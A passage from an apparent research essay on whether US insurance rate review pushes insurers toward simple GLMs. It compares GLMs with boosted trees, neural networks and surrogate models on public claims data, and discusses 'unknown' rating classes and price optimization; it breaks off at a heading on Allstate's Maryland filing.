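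These answers came only from the 24 car insurers and 58 home insurers that had no AI and no plans for any. The 92 car insurers and 47 home insurers that had AI elsewhere in the business but not in rating are more informative, because they evidently had some expertise and some use for AI yet chose not to set prices with it. The regulators don't appear to have asked them why.

Life insurance offers a rough check, because life insurers generally don't need approval for their premiums. If review were the main obstacle to complex models, life insurers should be ahead. In the 2023 life survey, only 58% of 161 insurers were using, planning or exploring AI, even though that survey explicitly counted GLMs and GAMs as machine learning. Life insurers may have other reasons to lag, since most of their policies go many years without a claim and new data accumulates slowly. (The breakdown by function for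 life insurers is unusable. It lists 128 companies under marketing, when only 94 had any AI or plans for it.)

### What practitioners said about GLMs

Interviews provide better evidence than the surveys that rate review led insurers to choose simpler models. For *Insurance Regulatory Issues in the United States* (2019), Akinyemi, Parker and colleagues reviewed the literature for the Society of Actuaries and interviewed 12 people from insurers, consultancies and regulators. They concluded that GLMs had become the most common technique for analyzing many characteristics together "because of their relative transparency". They expected machine learning to be more accurate but harder to explain to regulators and others. They also found that some companies were limiting their use of advanced methods until regulators issued comprehensive guidance.

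This is direct evidence that regulation influenced the choice of model at some companies, though 12 interviewees are too few to estimate how many. Other companies in the report lacked the money, time or staff for advanced methods. Akinyemi and colleagues also found that property and casualty insurers, whose prices states do review, were further along in using predictive models than life insurers.

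Insurers have their own reasons to want a transparent model. The interviewees broadly agreed that both business staff and technical experts should understand how the company sets its prices. They also recommended adding complexity only when it materially improves the model. A manager who must approve a 12% increase for some customers will want to know the reason for it, even if no regulator asks. Insurers' quoting systems also often store prices as tables of factors, and a GLM fits directly into that format.

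If insurers were waiting for guidance, tree-based filings should have increased after the NAIC published its appendix on tree-based models in 2022. This would be easy to check with a yearly count of filed models by type.

### Counts of filed models

No such count seems to be public. The closest is S&P Global Market Intelligence's keyword search of filings from 2019 to 2021. It found 15 mentions of XGBoost, a popular program for building GBMs, and three of k-nearest neighbors, a method that estimates a value for one property from the most similar properties on record. The number of mentions of random forests was between those two.

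These numbers are very small. For comparison, ZestyAI (2026), which sells an AI tool for analyzing filings, counted 20,183 approved rate filings for home, personal car and commercial property insurance in the 12 months to May 8, 2026. But many filings only adjust the average price and contain no new model, so a better comparison would be with the number of filings that introduced or replaced a model. Nobody has published that number.

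A keyword search can also undercount or overcount. It misses a GBM if the filing is confidential, or if the insurer used different software and different words. A mention also doesn't always refer to a pricing model. Just Auto, a start-up, mentioned a random forest that a data partner used to detect when drivers were handling their phones. Travelers and Liberty Mutual filed k-nearest neighbors, which helps insurers estimate a property's exposure to loss when they have no data on that property. Root, another start-up, did use a random forest to develop factors for drivers. S&P gave up counting neural networks because Ohio asks every insurer what type of model it uses and gives "neural network" as an example, which filled the results with false matches.

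Even if the count of 15 were accurate, it wouldn't show why so few filings mention XGBoost. Insurers might have feared objections from regulators, or most of them might have only just started trying it.

Regulators could produce better numbers. The NAIC's shared database of model reviews would be an obvious source, but only regulators can see it. The NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force August 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025) describe regulators' work to make filing data more useful, but that project was at a very early stage and began with indices of how much rates had changed, not with model types. Cole and colleagues propose that insurers report every year which parts of the business use AI. This would replace the aging surveys, but it wouldn't distinguish an insurer that prices with a GBM from one that files a GLM and uses AI to choose its variables.

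### Places without prior approval

Researchers don't appear to have compared the models filed in prior approval states with those filed elsewhere. One of S&P's examples suggests that the two groups of states may differ less than their legal labels imply. Illinois regulators questioned GEICO about its random forest even though the state did not require prior approval for car insurance at the time. Insurers also tend to build one model for many states, so if an insurer chooses a GLM to satisfy its strictest regulator, customers in the other states get the GLM too.

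The United Kingdom is a cleaner comparison, because insurers there don't submit their pricing models to a regulator for approval. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports on a survey of financial firms, in which insurance pricing and underwriting were among the areas where firms had deployed machine learning most fully, according to the technology news site The Stack. In the US surveys, by contrast, rating was near the bottom for both car and home insurers.

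Burning Cost's *Module 3*, part of a training course on insurance pricing, says that the major UK car and home insurers use GBMs in production but also keep GLMs, for reasons other than performance. A training course is weak evidence about a whole industry. If it is right, though, the British experience is consistent with rate review discouraging GBMs, but it also shows that insurers keep GLMs without rate review. Many British drivers also buy through price comparison websites, where an insurer that underprices a group of customers can quickly attract a lot of them. That gives British insurers an unusually strong reason to price accurately, so the contrast with the United States can't all be due to regulation.

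In the European Union, the Solvency II directive bars member states from requiring systematic prior approval of most non-life insurance prices. They may require approval of increases only as part of a general system of price controls. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019), by Roel Henckaerts and colleagues, still called GLMs the industry standard, 25 years after an earlier EU directive had ended routine approval. European insurers should have replaced GLMs sooner if prior approval were what kept insurers using them. This is the best evidence that habit, data and software help explain the American pattern.

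Regulation may still matter. The same paper describes pricing models as "heavily regulated" and treats the need to look inside them as a challenge for machine learning. For example, EU insurers have been unable to charge men and women different prices since December 2012, and an insurer has to know what its model is doing to be sure the model complies. Europe is therefore a better test of the narrower claim about prior approval than of the broader one about legal scrutiny.

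More recent European figures are too general to help answer the question. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed the market in 2023. Its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) found that 50% of non-life insurers used AI and another 30% expected to within three years. The total of 80% lies between the American figures of 88% for car insurers and 70% for home insurers. But it covers every kind of AI in every part of the company, so two markets with the same total could have very different pricing models.

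### How to measure the effect

A better study would follow the same insurers while a state changes its filing law. Louisiana's move from prior approval to file-and-use in May 2024 is one opportunity. For every filing that introduces or replaces a pricing model, a researcher would record the insurer, the date and the type of model, and do the same in states whose laws stayed the same. The estimate is then

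effect = (Louisiana's share of GBMs after − before) − (other states' share after − before)

The second bracket subtracts changes that happened everywhere, such as better software or more staff who can build a GBM. Suppose 4 of 40 new models in Louisiana were GBMs before the change and 10 of 40 were afterwards, a rise from 10% to 25%. If the share elsewhere rose from 15% to 22% over the same period, the estimated effect is 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points.

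With so few filings, however, the standard error of the Louisiana change alone is also about 8 points, so the result could easily be chance. The researcher would need several states that changed their laws. New York's return to prior approval in November 2026 will eventually add a case in the opposite direction, but at the same time the state restricted the characteristics insurers can use, which may also change their models. New York's switch from prior approval to flex rating in 2009 probably came too early to reveal anything about GBMs, but it might show whether looser rules sped up the adoption of GLMs.

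Collecting the data looks feasible. The consulting firm Milliman downloaded home insurance filings from California, New York and Texas for January 2020 to June 2023, used machine learning to sort them by topic, and had lawyers, actuaries and former regulators check the topics. Sorting filings by type of model would take more care, because a readable table of tiers can be based on a GBM, and the researcher would have to record both.

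The study could also compare states by how long each department takes to review a filing, which avoids disputes over which states count as prior approval. ZestyAI found that approval can take one day in Wisconsin and more than eight months in California. But complex models may slow down a review, so the researcher should measure each department's speed on filings that contain no new model.

National models are harder to study. If an insurer uses the same GLM in 30 states to satisfy its strictest regulator, a change in Louisiana's law won't alter what it files there, and the study will find no effect even though regulation determined the insurer's choice of model. Insurers that operate in only one state would give a clearer answer, but they are often small and may not have the staff to build a GBM under any law.

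The best evidence is probably in insurers' internal records. A modelling team often builds several candidate models and compares their accuracy before the company picks one. Records of those comparisons would show how often a company filed a GLM even though a GBM was more accurate, and perhaps whether anyone mentioned the regulator when making the decision. Insurers would be reluctant to share them. An easier first step would be for the NAIC to repeat its surveys and also ask insurers that use AI elsewhere why they don't use it to set prices.

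## How much accuracy do simpler models lose, and how much can be recovered?

A carefully built GLM predicts car insurance claims almost as well as the best opaque models. In the main public comparisons, its score on the usual error measure for claim frequency ranges from no worse than the best model's to about 2% worse. That percentage understates the difference, because claims are so random that even a perfect model would barely improve the score. Modellers have recovered up to a third of the gap by adding patterns found with an opaque model to a GLM.

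### Scoring predictions of rare events

Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups of drivers, and every claim costs $8,000. One group has 0.05 claims per car per year, which costs the insurer $400 per car. The other has 0.075, which costs $600. If the insurer can't tell the groups apart, it predicts 0.0625 claims per car and charges everybody $500, leaving aside expenses and profit.

The usual score for such predictions is the Poisson deviance. (The Poisson distribution is the standard assumption about how random counts, such as claims, vary.) For n policies,

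deviance = (2/n) × Σ [ y × ln(y/μ) − (y − μ) ]

Here y is the number of claims a policy had and μ is the number the model predicted. The first term counts as zero when there was no claim. Lower values are better. With a prediction of 0.0625, a policy contributes 0.125 if it has no claim and 3.67 if it has one. With a prediction of 0.075, it contributes 0.15 or 3.33. A higher prediction therefore raises the contribution a little in the many years without a claim and lowers it by more in the few years with one.

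A perfect model, which predicts the true frequency for each group, would lower the insurer's expected deviance from 0.3521 to 0.3496, or by 0.7%. Nearly all of the deviance comes from not knowing which drivers will crash this year, and no model can remove that uncertainty. Yet the insurer would now know that half its customers cost 50% more than the other half, so a difference of a few tenths of a percent can matter a great deal. A difference that small can also be due to chance. In a test on only 1,000 policies, the flat prediction would beat the perfect one about one time in five.

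For claim severity, researchers use a similar score called the gamma deviance, which suits amounts with a few very large values. Neither score is much use for comparing results across data sets, because both depend on how common claims are and how the researchers cleaned the data.

Deviance measures how close the predictions are, but an insurer may care more about whether a rival's prices would sort its customers better than its own do. One version of the Gini index measures this. For each policy, the analyst divides the rival's premium by the insurer's own, sorts the policies from the lowest ratio to the highest, and adds up the shares of the insurer's premiums and claims down the list. If the rival charges one group $400 and the other $600, the $400 group comes first. It accounts for 50% of the insurer's premiums but only 40% of its claims. Plotting the share of claims against the share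 of premiums gives a line below the diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between the two. Here it is 0.10, usually written as 10. If the rival's prices contained no extra information, the first half of the list would account for half the claims and the index would be zero.

### GLMs against boosted trees and neural networks

In *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, Henckaerts and colleagues tested tree-based models on a Belgian portfolio of 163,212 car insurance policyholders from 1997. They divided the policyholders into six parts and tested each model six times, each time holding out a different part for the test and building the model on the other five. Within those five parts, they tried many settings for each model, such as the number of trees, and kept the settings that predicted best on data left out of the fitting.

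The GBM had the lowest frequency deviance in all six tests. The GLM and an additive model tied for second, ahead of a random forest and a single decision tree. The random forests contained up to 5,000 trees, so complexity alone did not ensure accuracy.

For severity, no model was clearly best. Only customers who had a claim provide data on its cost, and the amounts vary enormously. In five of the six severity tests, the best GBM consisted of trees with a single split each. A sum of such trees has no interactions, so an insurer could file it as one table per characteristic, which makes it legible even though it is a GBM.

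In *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025) extended the comparison to neural networks and three more countries, using the same six-part testing. They also built hybrids, in which a neural network corrects the predictions of a finished GBM or GLM. The table averages their six test results for claim frequency. A negative number means a lower deviance than the GLM's.

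| Data | Policies | GLM deviance | GBM | Neural network | Network correcting a GBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67,856 | 0.3745 | −0.1% | +0.3% | −0.5% |
| Belgium | 163,212 | 0.5319 | −0.4% | +0.1% | −0.6% |
| France | 668,897 | 0.2443 | −1.5% | −1.5% | −2.0% |
| Norway | 183,999 | 0.2701 | 0.0% | +0.6% | 0.0% |

A plain neural network performed worse than the GLM in three of the four countries. The hybrid performed best, and on the one test part where Holvoet and colleagues checked for statistical significance, it beat the GLM in every country except Norway. The Norwegian data contain only four characteristics, all already grouped into categories, so a flexible model can find few patterns that the GLM misses. Holvoet and colleagues concluded that the GLM was sufficient for Norway.

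France has the most policies and the largest gap. Size is a plausible reason, because a flexible model needs many claims to distinguish a real interaction from noise, but four data sets are too few to tell. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, studied the effect of size directly by training GLMs and neural networks on growing shares of a portfolio with about 4.5 million policy records. He left GBMs for later work. For the best neural models, each doubling of the data removed about 25% of the remaining distance between their deviance and the lower limit of his fitted curve. According to that curve, going from 225,000 records to 4.5 million lowers the deviance by 1.6%, about as much as replacing the GLM with a GBM did in France. Large insurers have millions of records and often far more characteristics than the public data sets, so the public comparisons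 may understate how much accuracy these insurers lose by using a GLM.

### A contrary result on the French data

A more recent test seems to reverse the ranking. *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) compared a GLM with a GBM built with XGBoost on the French and Belgian data, using five-part testing. The GLM predicted claim frequency better in both countries. In France, XGBoost's deviance was 0.344, 16% worse than the GLM's 0.296.

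That gap is suspiciously large, given that a perfect model in the two-group example improved the score by only 0.7%. The likely cause is XGBoost's settings. Deprez and colleagues used 500 trees and a learning rate of 0.01, without tuning. When Henckaerts and colleagues tuned their GBMs on the Belgian data at the same learning rate, the best frequency models had between 1,400 and 2,700 trees. The result is a warning that a badly tuned GBM can be much worse than a GLM, but it doesn't show that GBMs are less accurate in general.

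The test focused on TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial data tables. An insurer enters its past policies and new customers together, and TabPFN produces predictions in one pass, without the usual step of fitting the model to the insurer's own claims. This could appeal to a company with little data.

TabPFN did not come close to the GLM on frequency. Its best deviance was 0.343 in France and 0.563 in Belgium, where the GLM scored 0.551. This is partly because TabPFN has no built-in way to account for how long each policy was in force. A GLM assumes that a customer insured for six months has half the expected claims of one insured for a year, while TabPFN has to learn that from the data. TabPFN was more competitive on severity, where data are scarce. One version narrowly beat the GLM in Belgium and another beat it in France, but the French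 scores varied so much between the five tests that the ranking there is uncertain.

TabPFN also has no coefficients for a reviewer to read, and it could take several minutes to price one test part. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) reviews this kind of model more broadly and finds that strong results on general benchmarks do not yet establish a consistent advantage for insurance pricing. So as of late 2026, a GBM or a GBM-based hybrid is still the standard that a legible model has to match.

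### Turning a GBM into a GLM

An insurer that has built a GBM but wants to file a GLM can use the GBM to improve the GLM. Henckaerts and two coauthors designed a procedure for doing this with GBMs, and Holvoet and colleagues applied it to their best hybrid.

The modeller begins by finding out which characteristics and interactions matter. For each characteristic, the software draws a partial dependence plot. If the line is flat, the modeller can drop the characteristic. For each pair, the modeller checks how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. One measure of this, Friedman's H-statistic, runs from 0 for no interaction to 1 for a pure interaction. In one of the Belgian GBMs, the highest value was 0.27, for latitude and longitude, which are only meaningful together. Fuel type and engine power were next at 0.17, because extra horsepower raised claims somewhat more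 in gasoline cars than in diesels.

Then an algorithm groups the values. If the average predicted frequency is about 0.20 for drivers aged 18 to 21, 0.16 from 22 to 29, 0.12 from 30 to 69, and 0.14 above that, dozens of separate ages become four groups. With too few groups the GLM loses real differences, and with too many it has factors that depend on a handful of claims.

The modeller then fits GLMs to the grouped data, trying different combinations of characteristics and interactions. Holvoet and colleagues kept the combination with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra coefficient. The factors are estimated from actual claims, and the opaque model supplies only the groups and the candidate interactions. The Illinois regulators suggested that GEICO do something slightly different and fit a GLM to the predictions of its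 random forest.

Finally, the modeller tests the surrogate on customers that none of the models has used, and calculates

share recovered = (GLM deviance − surrogate deviance) / (GLM deviance − opaque model's deviance)

These are the frequency results on one test part:

| Data | Ordinary GLM | Surrogate GLM | Opaque hybrid | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 34% |
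| Belgium | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 17% |
| France | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 35% |

Only the French improvement was statistically significant. The ordinary GLM was also a strong benchmark, because the researchers had already used an additive model to choose its groups. A surrogate might recover more accuracy when compared with a GLM that an actuary builds by hand.

The improvement also made the model somewhat less legible. The ordinary French GLM used six characteristics and no interactions, while the surrogate used eight characteristics and nine interactions. One interaction combined the car's make with the region. With 11 groups of makes and 21 regions, it could need a grid of 231 cells, although the grouping step reduces this. A reviewer could still read the whole model, but it would take much longer.

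Surrogates also tend to miss the extremes. Holvoet and colleagues compared predictions for three French customers. The surrogate and the hybrid gave nearly the same predictions for the low-risk and medium-risk customers. For the third, a 72-year-old in Corsica with a very bad claims record and a one-year-old diesel car, the hybrid predicted 0.519 claims a year and the surrogate predicted 0.361, about 30% less. One customer isn't enough to show which model was right, but the surrogate slightly underestimated claims among the riskiest French customers as a group.

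For severity, the procedure produced a less accurate model than the ordinary GLM in two countries. The French surrogate's deviance was 4% higher than the GLM's, and the Belgian surrogate's was also higher. The hybrid had also scored worse than the GLM on both tests, so it had no extra accuracy to transfer. An insurer should check that its opaque model is more accurate than its GLM before building a surrogate from it.

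### Models that are legible from the start

An alternative is to build a flexible model in a form that people can read. The explainable boosting machine, probably the best-tested recent example, is a generalized additive model whose curves come from boosted trees. Each tree in an ordinary GBM can use any combination of characteristics, but this algorithm makes a small correction using one characteristic, moves on to the next, and cycles through them thousands of times. The corrections for each characteristic, such as driver age, add up to a single stepped curve. The modeller can then allow a limited number of pairs of characteristics, with each pair shown as a grid.

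*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) compares an explainable boosting machine with several alternatives on French accidental damage claims from 2012 to 2021. It uses 80% of the data to build the models and 20% to test them. The percentages below show each model's deviance relative to a surrogate GLM derived from the explainable boosting machine.

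| Model | What a reviewer can read | Severity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with smooth curves | One curve per characteristic | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Explainable boosting, no pairs | One stepped curve per characteristic | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Explainable boosting with pairs | The curves plus some two-way grids | −0.6% | −0.1% |
| Neural additive model | One curve per characteristic, from small networks | +1.1% | +0.3% |
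| LocalGLMnet | A separate set of coefficients for each customer | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| XGBoost | Summaries only | −0.4% | 0.0% |

A legible model predicted claim severity better than XGBoost. The differences in deviance between models are small, but for this data set they can be compared with a baseline that predicts the same average amount for every claim. The baseline has a deviance of 0.8029. The surrogate GLM lowers that to 0.7364 and the best model to 0.7318, so the GLM achieves about 94% of the best model's improvement.

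The results deserve some caution because two of the three authors work for Addactis, which supplied the data, and there was only one test set. The paper's two significance tests gave conflicting results on whether the surrogate GLM or XGBoost was better on severity. For frequency, Krúpová and colleagues limited XGBoost to at most 100 shallow trees to prevent it from fitting noise, which may partly explain its tie with the GLM. The best frequency model, 1.1% better than the GLM, was a different kind of boosted additive model, which they consider harder to interpret because its trees can combine characteristics in complicated ways.

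The additive form also helps a reviewer because Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the characteristics, reproduce the model's curves exactly when there are no interactions (at least under the most common way of calculating them). For one customer priced with XGBoost, Krúpová and colleagues found contributions that depended on combinations of up to eight characteristics, which standard Shapley values do not show.

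Penalized regression helps when a GLM has many factors and few claims behind some of them. It works much like the old actuarial method of credibility. In the version Richman describes, an estimate based on n car-years gets a weight of n/(n + k), where k reflects how noisy the claims are. Suppose k is 400 and a rare make of car has 100 car-years of data and an apparent factor of 1.6. Its weight is 0.2, so the factor shrinks to 1.12. But penalized regression can't find an interaction that nobody listed as a candidate, so it won't close the part of the accuracy gap that comes from interactions. Neither Holvoet and colleagues nor Krúpová and colleagues tested penalized regression separately.

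Neural networks built around a GLM promise to keep the readable part and add what it misses. In the simplest version,

prediction = GLM prediction × e^(network output)

If the GLM predicts 0.08 claims and the network's output is 0.2, the correction multiplies the prediction by 1.22, giving 0.098. A reviewer can trace the 0.08 through the GLM's factors but can't trace the 1.22. In tests by Holvoet and colleagues, this version changed the frequency deviance by less than 0.2% in every country. A more flexible version, which can also change how much weight the GLM's prediction gets, improved on the GLM by 0.4% in Australia, 0.5% in Belgium and 0.9% in France. It did better than a plain GBM in Australia and Belgium but worse in France. However, the GLM explains less of the price as the network contributes more.

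LocalGLMnet goes further and uses a network to produce the coefficients themselves. Each customer's price looks like a GLM calculation, but the factor for driver age may be 1.4 for one customer and 1.2 for another, and the reasons for the difference are inside the network. This format is good for explaining a bill to a customer but much less useful to a reviewer who wants to check the whole model by reading it, because there is no single list of factors.

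### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who build models for high-stakes decisions should use legible models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She pointed out that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. She also disputed that legible models are usually less accurate. When data are noisy, so many different models predict almost equally well that at least one of them is likely to be legible.

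This argument fits insurance pricing unusually well, because claims are very noisy and the data are mostly tables of characteristics that are meaningful by themselves, such as a driver's age. The comparisons largely support her argument. In the Norwegian comparison, the GLM did as well as every other model, and on the Addactis severity data a legible model did best. Her objection to explanations applies to a surrogate GLM only if the insurer keeps charging the opaque model's prices.

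The French frequency data are the clearest counterexample. The hybrid beat the GLM by 2% on those data, and even a surrogate with nine interactions recovered only about a third of the gap. Rudin's argument makes it likely, though not certain, that a better legible model exists for them, but an insurer still has to find it. The neural additive model is legible by design, yet it did worse than the GLM on both tasks. The surrogates also required building the opaque model first, so a company that builds only simple models may miss interactions it could have filed.

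The argument is weaker still for photographs, text and sensor readings. A single pixel in a photograph of a roof has no meaning a reviewer could check, and no short list of factors will turn pixels into a judgment about the roof's condition. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerned data whose columns already mean something. Holvoet and colleagues expect deep learning to add more where insurers use images, text or records of driving behavior.

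### What a better model is worth

The Belgian comparison shows that models with similar deviance can produce very different premiums for individual customers. The GBM's deviance was only 0.4% lower than the GLM's, and both models produced nearly the same total premium. Yet for half the policyholders, the two premiums differed by more than 12%. Customers aged about 75 would have paid 30% less on average under the GBM.

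Henckaerts and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two models' prices by sorting the policies by the ratio of the GBM premium to the GLM premium and dividing them into five equal groups. Claims came to 84% of the GLM premiums in the group with the lowest ratios and 121% in the group with the highest. The GLM premiums were therefore too high for the first group and too low for the last. But the GBM premiums overcorrected, averaging 78% and 130% of the GLM's in those groups, and the GLM was more accurate in the three middle groups.

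The Gini index was 6.57 when the GLM was the insurer's current tariff and the GBM was the rival's. Half the index equals the profit, as a percentage of premiums, that the insurer could make by keeping only the policies that look profitable under the rival's model, averaged over every possible cutoff. An insurer using the GLM could therefore make about 3.3% by consulting the GBM. With the roles reversed, the index was 3.93, so an insurer using the GBM could make about 2% by consulting the GLM. These gains come from choosing customers, not from preventing accidents, and they assume that the insurer is free to drop the rest. They don't measure how much a better model reduces the cost of insurance as a whole.

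The same distinction matters for a rule that requires simpler models. If an insurer charges everyone in the earlier two groups $500, and each group has 1,000 drivers, it collects $1,000,000 and pays $1,000,000 in claims. Each driver in the $400 group pays $100 more than they cost the insurer, which covers the $100 shortfall on each driver in the $600 group.

Suppose a rival with a better model charges $400 and $600. Low-cost drivers can now save $100 by switching, while high-cost drivers save $100 by staying. Each low-cost driver who leaves takes away $100 that was paying for other drivers' claims. If 300 of them leave, the insurer collects $850,000, pays $880,000 and loses $30,000. If all 1,000 leave, it collects $500,000, pays $600,000 and loses $100,000. Raising the price to $600 would stop the loss, but by then half the customers have gone. This is called adverse selection, and it is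 why an insurer would hesitate to be the only one to adopt a simpler model, even if the model were only slightly less accurate.

If a rule instead prevents every insurer from telling the two groups apart, they all charge $500, the low-cost drivers have nowhere cheaper to go, and the insurer breaks even. Its predictions are as inaccurate as before, but it no longer loses money because of them. Half of the customers pay $100 too much and the other half pay $100 too little. Some low-cost drivers might respond by buying less cover, and high-cost drivers have less reason to choose a safer car. Estimates such as the 3.3% therefore probably overstate what insurers would lose under a rule that bound all of them.

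A real legibility requirement would fall between these cases, because it limits the form of the model and not the price. Suppose the best legible model can partly separate the groups and supports prices of $450 and $550. If every insurer uses it, none loses customers to a better model. If one insurer still charges everyone $500, it will lose some low-cost drivers to the others, and each departure still costs it $100. But those drivers save only $50 by switching, so fewer will probably switch. An insurer with better data or more skilled actuaries would keep an advantage even if every insurer had to file a GLM.

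The rule would also give insurers a reason to seek out the low-cost drivers in other ways. At $450, each low-cost driver still brings in $50 more than they cost, while each high-cost driver at $550 loses the insurer $50. An insurer that can't use its best model to set the price could still gain by using it to decide whom to advertise to or turn away.

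## What have reviewers found by reading the models?

Reviewers have found prices they considered unjustified, but mostly by examining rating tables, customer data and proposed premiums rather than by working out how a model makes its predictions. In the best-documented cases, the insurer lacked some information about a customer, or its prices depended on how likely a customer was to leave. An official, a reporter or a lawsuit made these cases public, so they don't show how often reviewers find something wrong.

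### Customers rated as "unknown"

Insurers used to get most of their information from the application form, but now they often buy it from data vendors. If the vendor has no data on a customer, the insurer may put that customer in a class called "unknown", which has its own factor.

Michael McKenney, whose department in Pennsylvania had objected to the 1,000% charge for customers with no known location, told the NAIC task force in November 2025 that "unknown" classes appeared in countless filings. In one, the vendor had no score for 45% of the policies, but the insurer still proposed to use the score in its prices. Information was often missing for reasons unrelated to the customer, such as a misspelled name, one wrong character in a vehicle's identification number, or an outage in the vendor's system. McKenney said insurers had claimed that "vendor system down" was a valid class of risk.

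His department gave an example from a filed table of factors for how long a customer had owned the car. A customer who had owned it for at least three years, but whose vendor record was blank, would be overcharged by 13.8% for cover against injuring other people, 9.3% for cover against damaging their property, 8.5% for collision cover and 16.3% for comprehensive cover, which pays for losses such as theft. The department found it hard to see why the insurer didn't ask on the application how long the customer had owned the car.

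Reviewers could find all of this from the table and a count of how many customers fell into each class, without understanding how the insurer had estimated its factors. The readable table made the problem easier to notice because "unknown" had its own line. A GBM might have no such line. XGBoost, for example, learns at each split which branch to send missing values down, so a blank record can have a different effect on each customer. A reviewer could still price the same customer with and without the missing information, but would have to think of doing so.

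### Why a factor of 1.00 can be a surcharge

Insurers sometimes give unknown customers a factor of 1.00 and call this neutral, since multiplying by one changes nothing. But these customers' premiums can still change, because adding a new characteristic to a rating plan usually changes the base premium.

Suppose every customer pays $1,000, and the insurer introduces two discounts, with factors of 0.90 and 0.70. (The task force used the same two factors in a letter asking for comments.) Suppose also that 40% of customers qualify for each discount and the other 20% are unknown. With a factor of 1.00 for the unknown customers, the average factor is

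0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.84

To collect as much money as before, the insurer has to raise the base premium to $1,000 / 0.84, or about $1,190, and the unknown customers pay that full amount. Pennsylvania recommended giving them the average factor of the known customers instead, which here is 0.80. The base premium then rises to $1,250, but the unknown customers pay $1,000, the same as before.

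| Class | Share of customers | Premium if unknown = 1.00 | Premium if unknown = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger discount (0.70) | 40% | $833 | $875 |
| Smaller discount (0.90) | 40% | $1,071 | $1,125 |
| Unknown | 20% | $1,190 | $1,000 |

Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary speaking at the request of the insurers' trade group APCIA, partly agreed. At the NAIC task force's August 2025 meeting, McKenney asked him about a discount with factors of 0.97 and 1.00. Mosley said he would give customers whose group was unknown 0.985, the average if the two groups are equally large, and that 1.00 was not neutral "if neutral means average".

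The table also shows that under the fairer treatment, known customers pay $42 or $54 more than they would if unknown customers had a factor of 1.00. Trade groups objected on similar grounds to giving unknown customers the best available factor, which would raise everyone else's premiums further.

### The insurers' defense of missing data

The insurers mainly argue that missing information can itself predict losses. If vendors lack data mostly on older cars, for example, customers with blank records will tend to have older cars, and their claims may differ from the average. An insurer can measure those claims and set a factor for the group. The task force accepted this reasoning in some cases, such as that of customers who have no credit history because they don't use credit.

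APCIA also argued that banning such characteristics would make prices less accurate overall. In its example, a quarter of customers are good risks, a quarter bad, a quarter in between, and a quarter unknown. If the insurer keeps the characteristic, fewer than a quarter of its customers pay the wrong price. If it drops it, the good and bad risks all pay the average, so half of its customers pay the wrong price. Mosley made the same argument at the August meeting, saying that three out of four customers would get a more accurate rate, and McKenney replied that the fourth would not.

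Both were right about the arithmetic, but the insurer could ask the customer for the missing information instead of dropping the characteristic. The trade groups said this would be expensive, that customers often don't know the answer, and that some would lie about things like mileage. These objections are reasonable for crash-test ratings, but not for how long someone has owned a car. And when data are missing because of a typing error or a computer failure, the argument that missing data predict losses fails, because the gap is unrelated to the risk.

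Even a meaningful gap in the data can lead to the wrong price. Risk and Regulatory Consulting, a firm that reviews filings for states, pointed out that a newly built house may not yet appear in a vendor's aerial photographs. The insurer then rates the roof as unknown, although a new roof would normally lower the price.

Regulators disagreed about what to do about missing data. Florida's representative said it was unworkable to ask every customer about every missing item. Phil Vigliaturo of Minnesota thought insurers probably should ask, but doubted that his agency would want to enforce it. He also said that if an insurer builds its model on data in which 60% of customers have a known value, and then obtains the value for 90% of customers, the model's factors may no longer be right. Missouri saw no need for the task force to act.

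Pennsylvania went ahead alone with guidance on missing data. In October 2025 it had suggested banning characteristics that were unknown for more than 10% of customers and allowing those unknown for less than 2.5%. In between, the insurer would have to ask for the information or tell customers what was missing. The guidance it issued was much looser. According to *Compliance Alerts* (2026), published by AAIS, which provides services to insurers, an insurer should not file a characteristic that would be unknown for 40% or more of the exposures written, and the department won't object to an unknown class that covers 10% or fewer. The guidance applies to personal insurance filings made since February 4, 2026. It would probably still rule out the score that was missing for 45% of policies, but not APCIA's example.

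### Prices based on willingness to pay

An earlier dispute concerned price optimization, which has no agreed definition. The version that worried regulators sets a price partly by predicting how the customer will react to it. Suppose two customers each cost an insurer $800 a year, including expenses. For each customer, the insurer looks for the price p with the highest

expected profit = (p − $800) × probability that the customer renews at p

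At $850, both customers have a 90% chance of renewing, so the expected profit from each is $45. At $900, a customer who never shops around might still have an 85% chance of renewing, for an expected profit of $85, while one who compares prices might have only a 40% chance, for an expected profit of $40. The insurer therefore charges the loyal customer $900 and the other $850, although they cost the same to insure.

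The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. It listed four practices as inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination: basing prices on a customer's sensitivity to price, tendency to shop around, tendency to ask questions or complain, or individually estimated likelihood of staying. It did not object to finely detailed pricing if the differences reflect costs. By October 2025, more than twenty states had issued some form of the paper's model bulletin, according to Pennsylvania's insurance department.

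Reviewers had seldom found price optimization on their own. The white paper cites a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells price optimization software, in which 45% of large insurers said they used some form of it, but state regulators reported few filings that identified it. The paper suggests that insurers may not have disclosed it clearly, or may have used it outside the filed rating plan. It also says that regulators lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' modelling and calculations independently.

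### Allstate's Maryland filing

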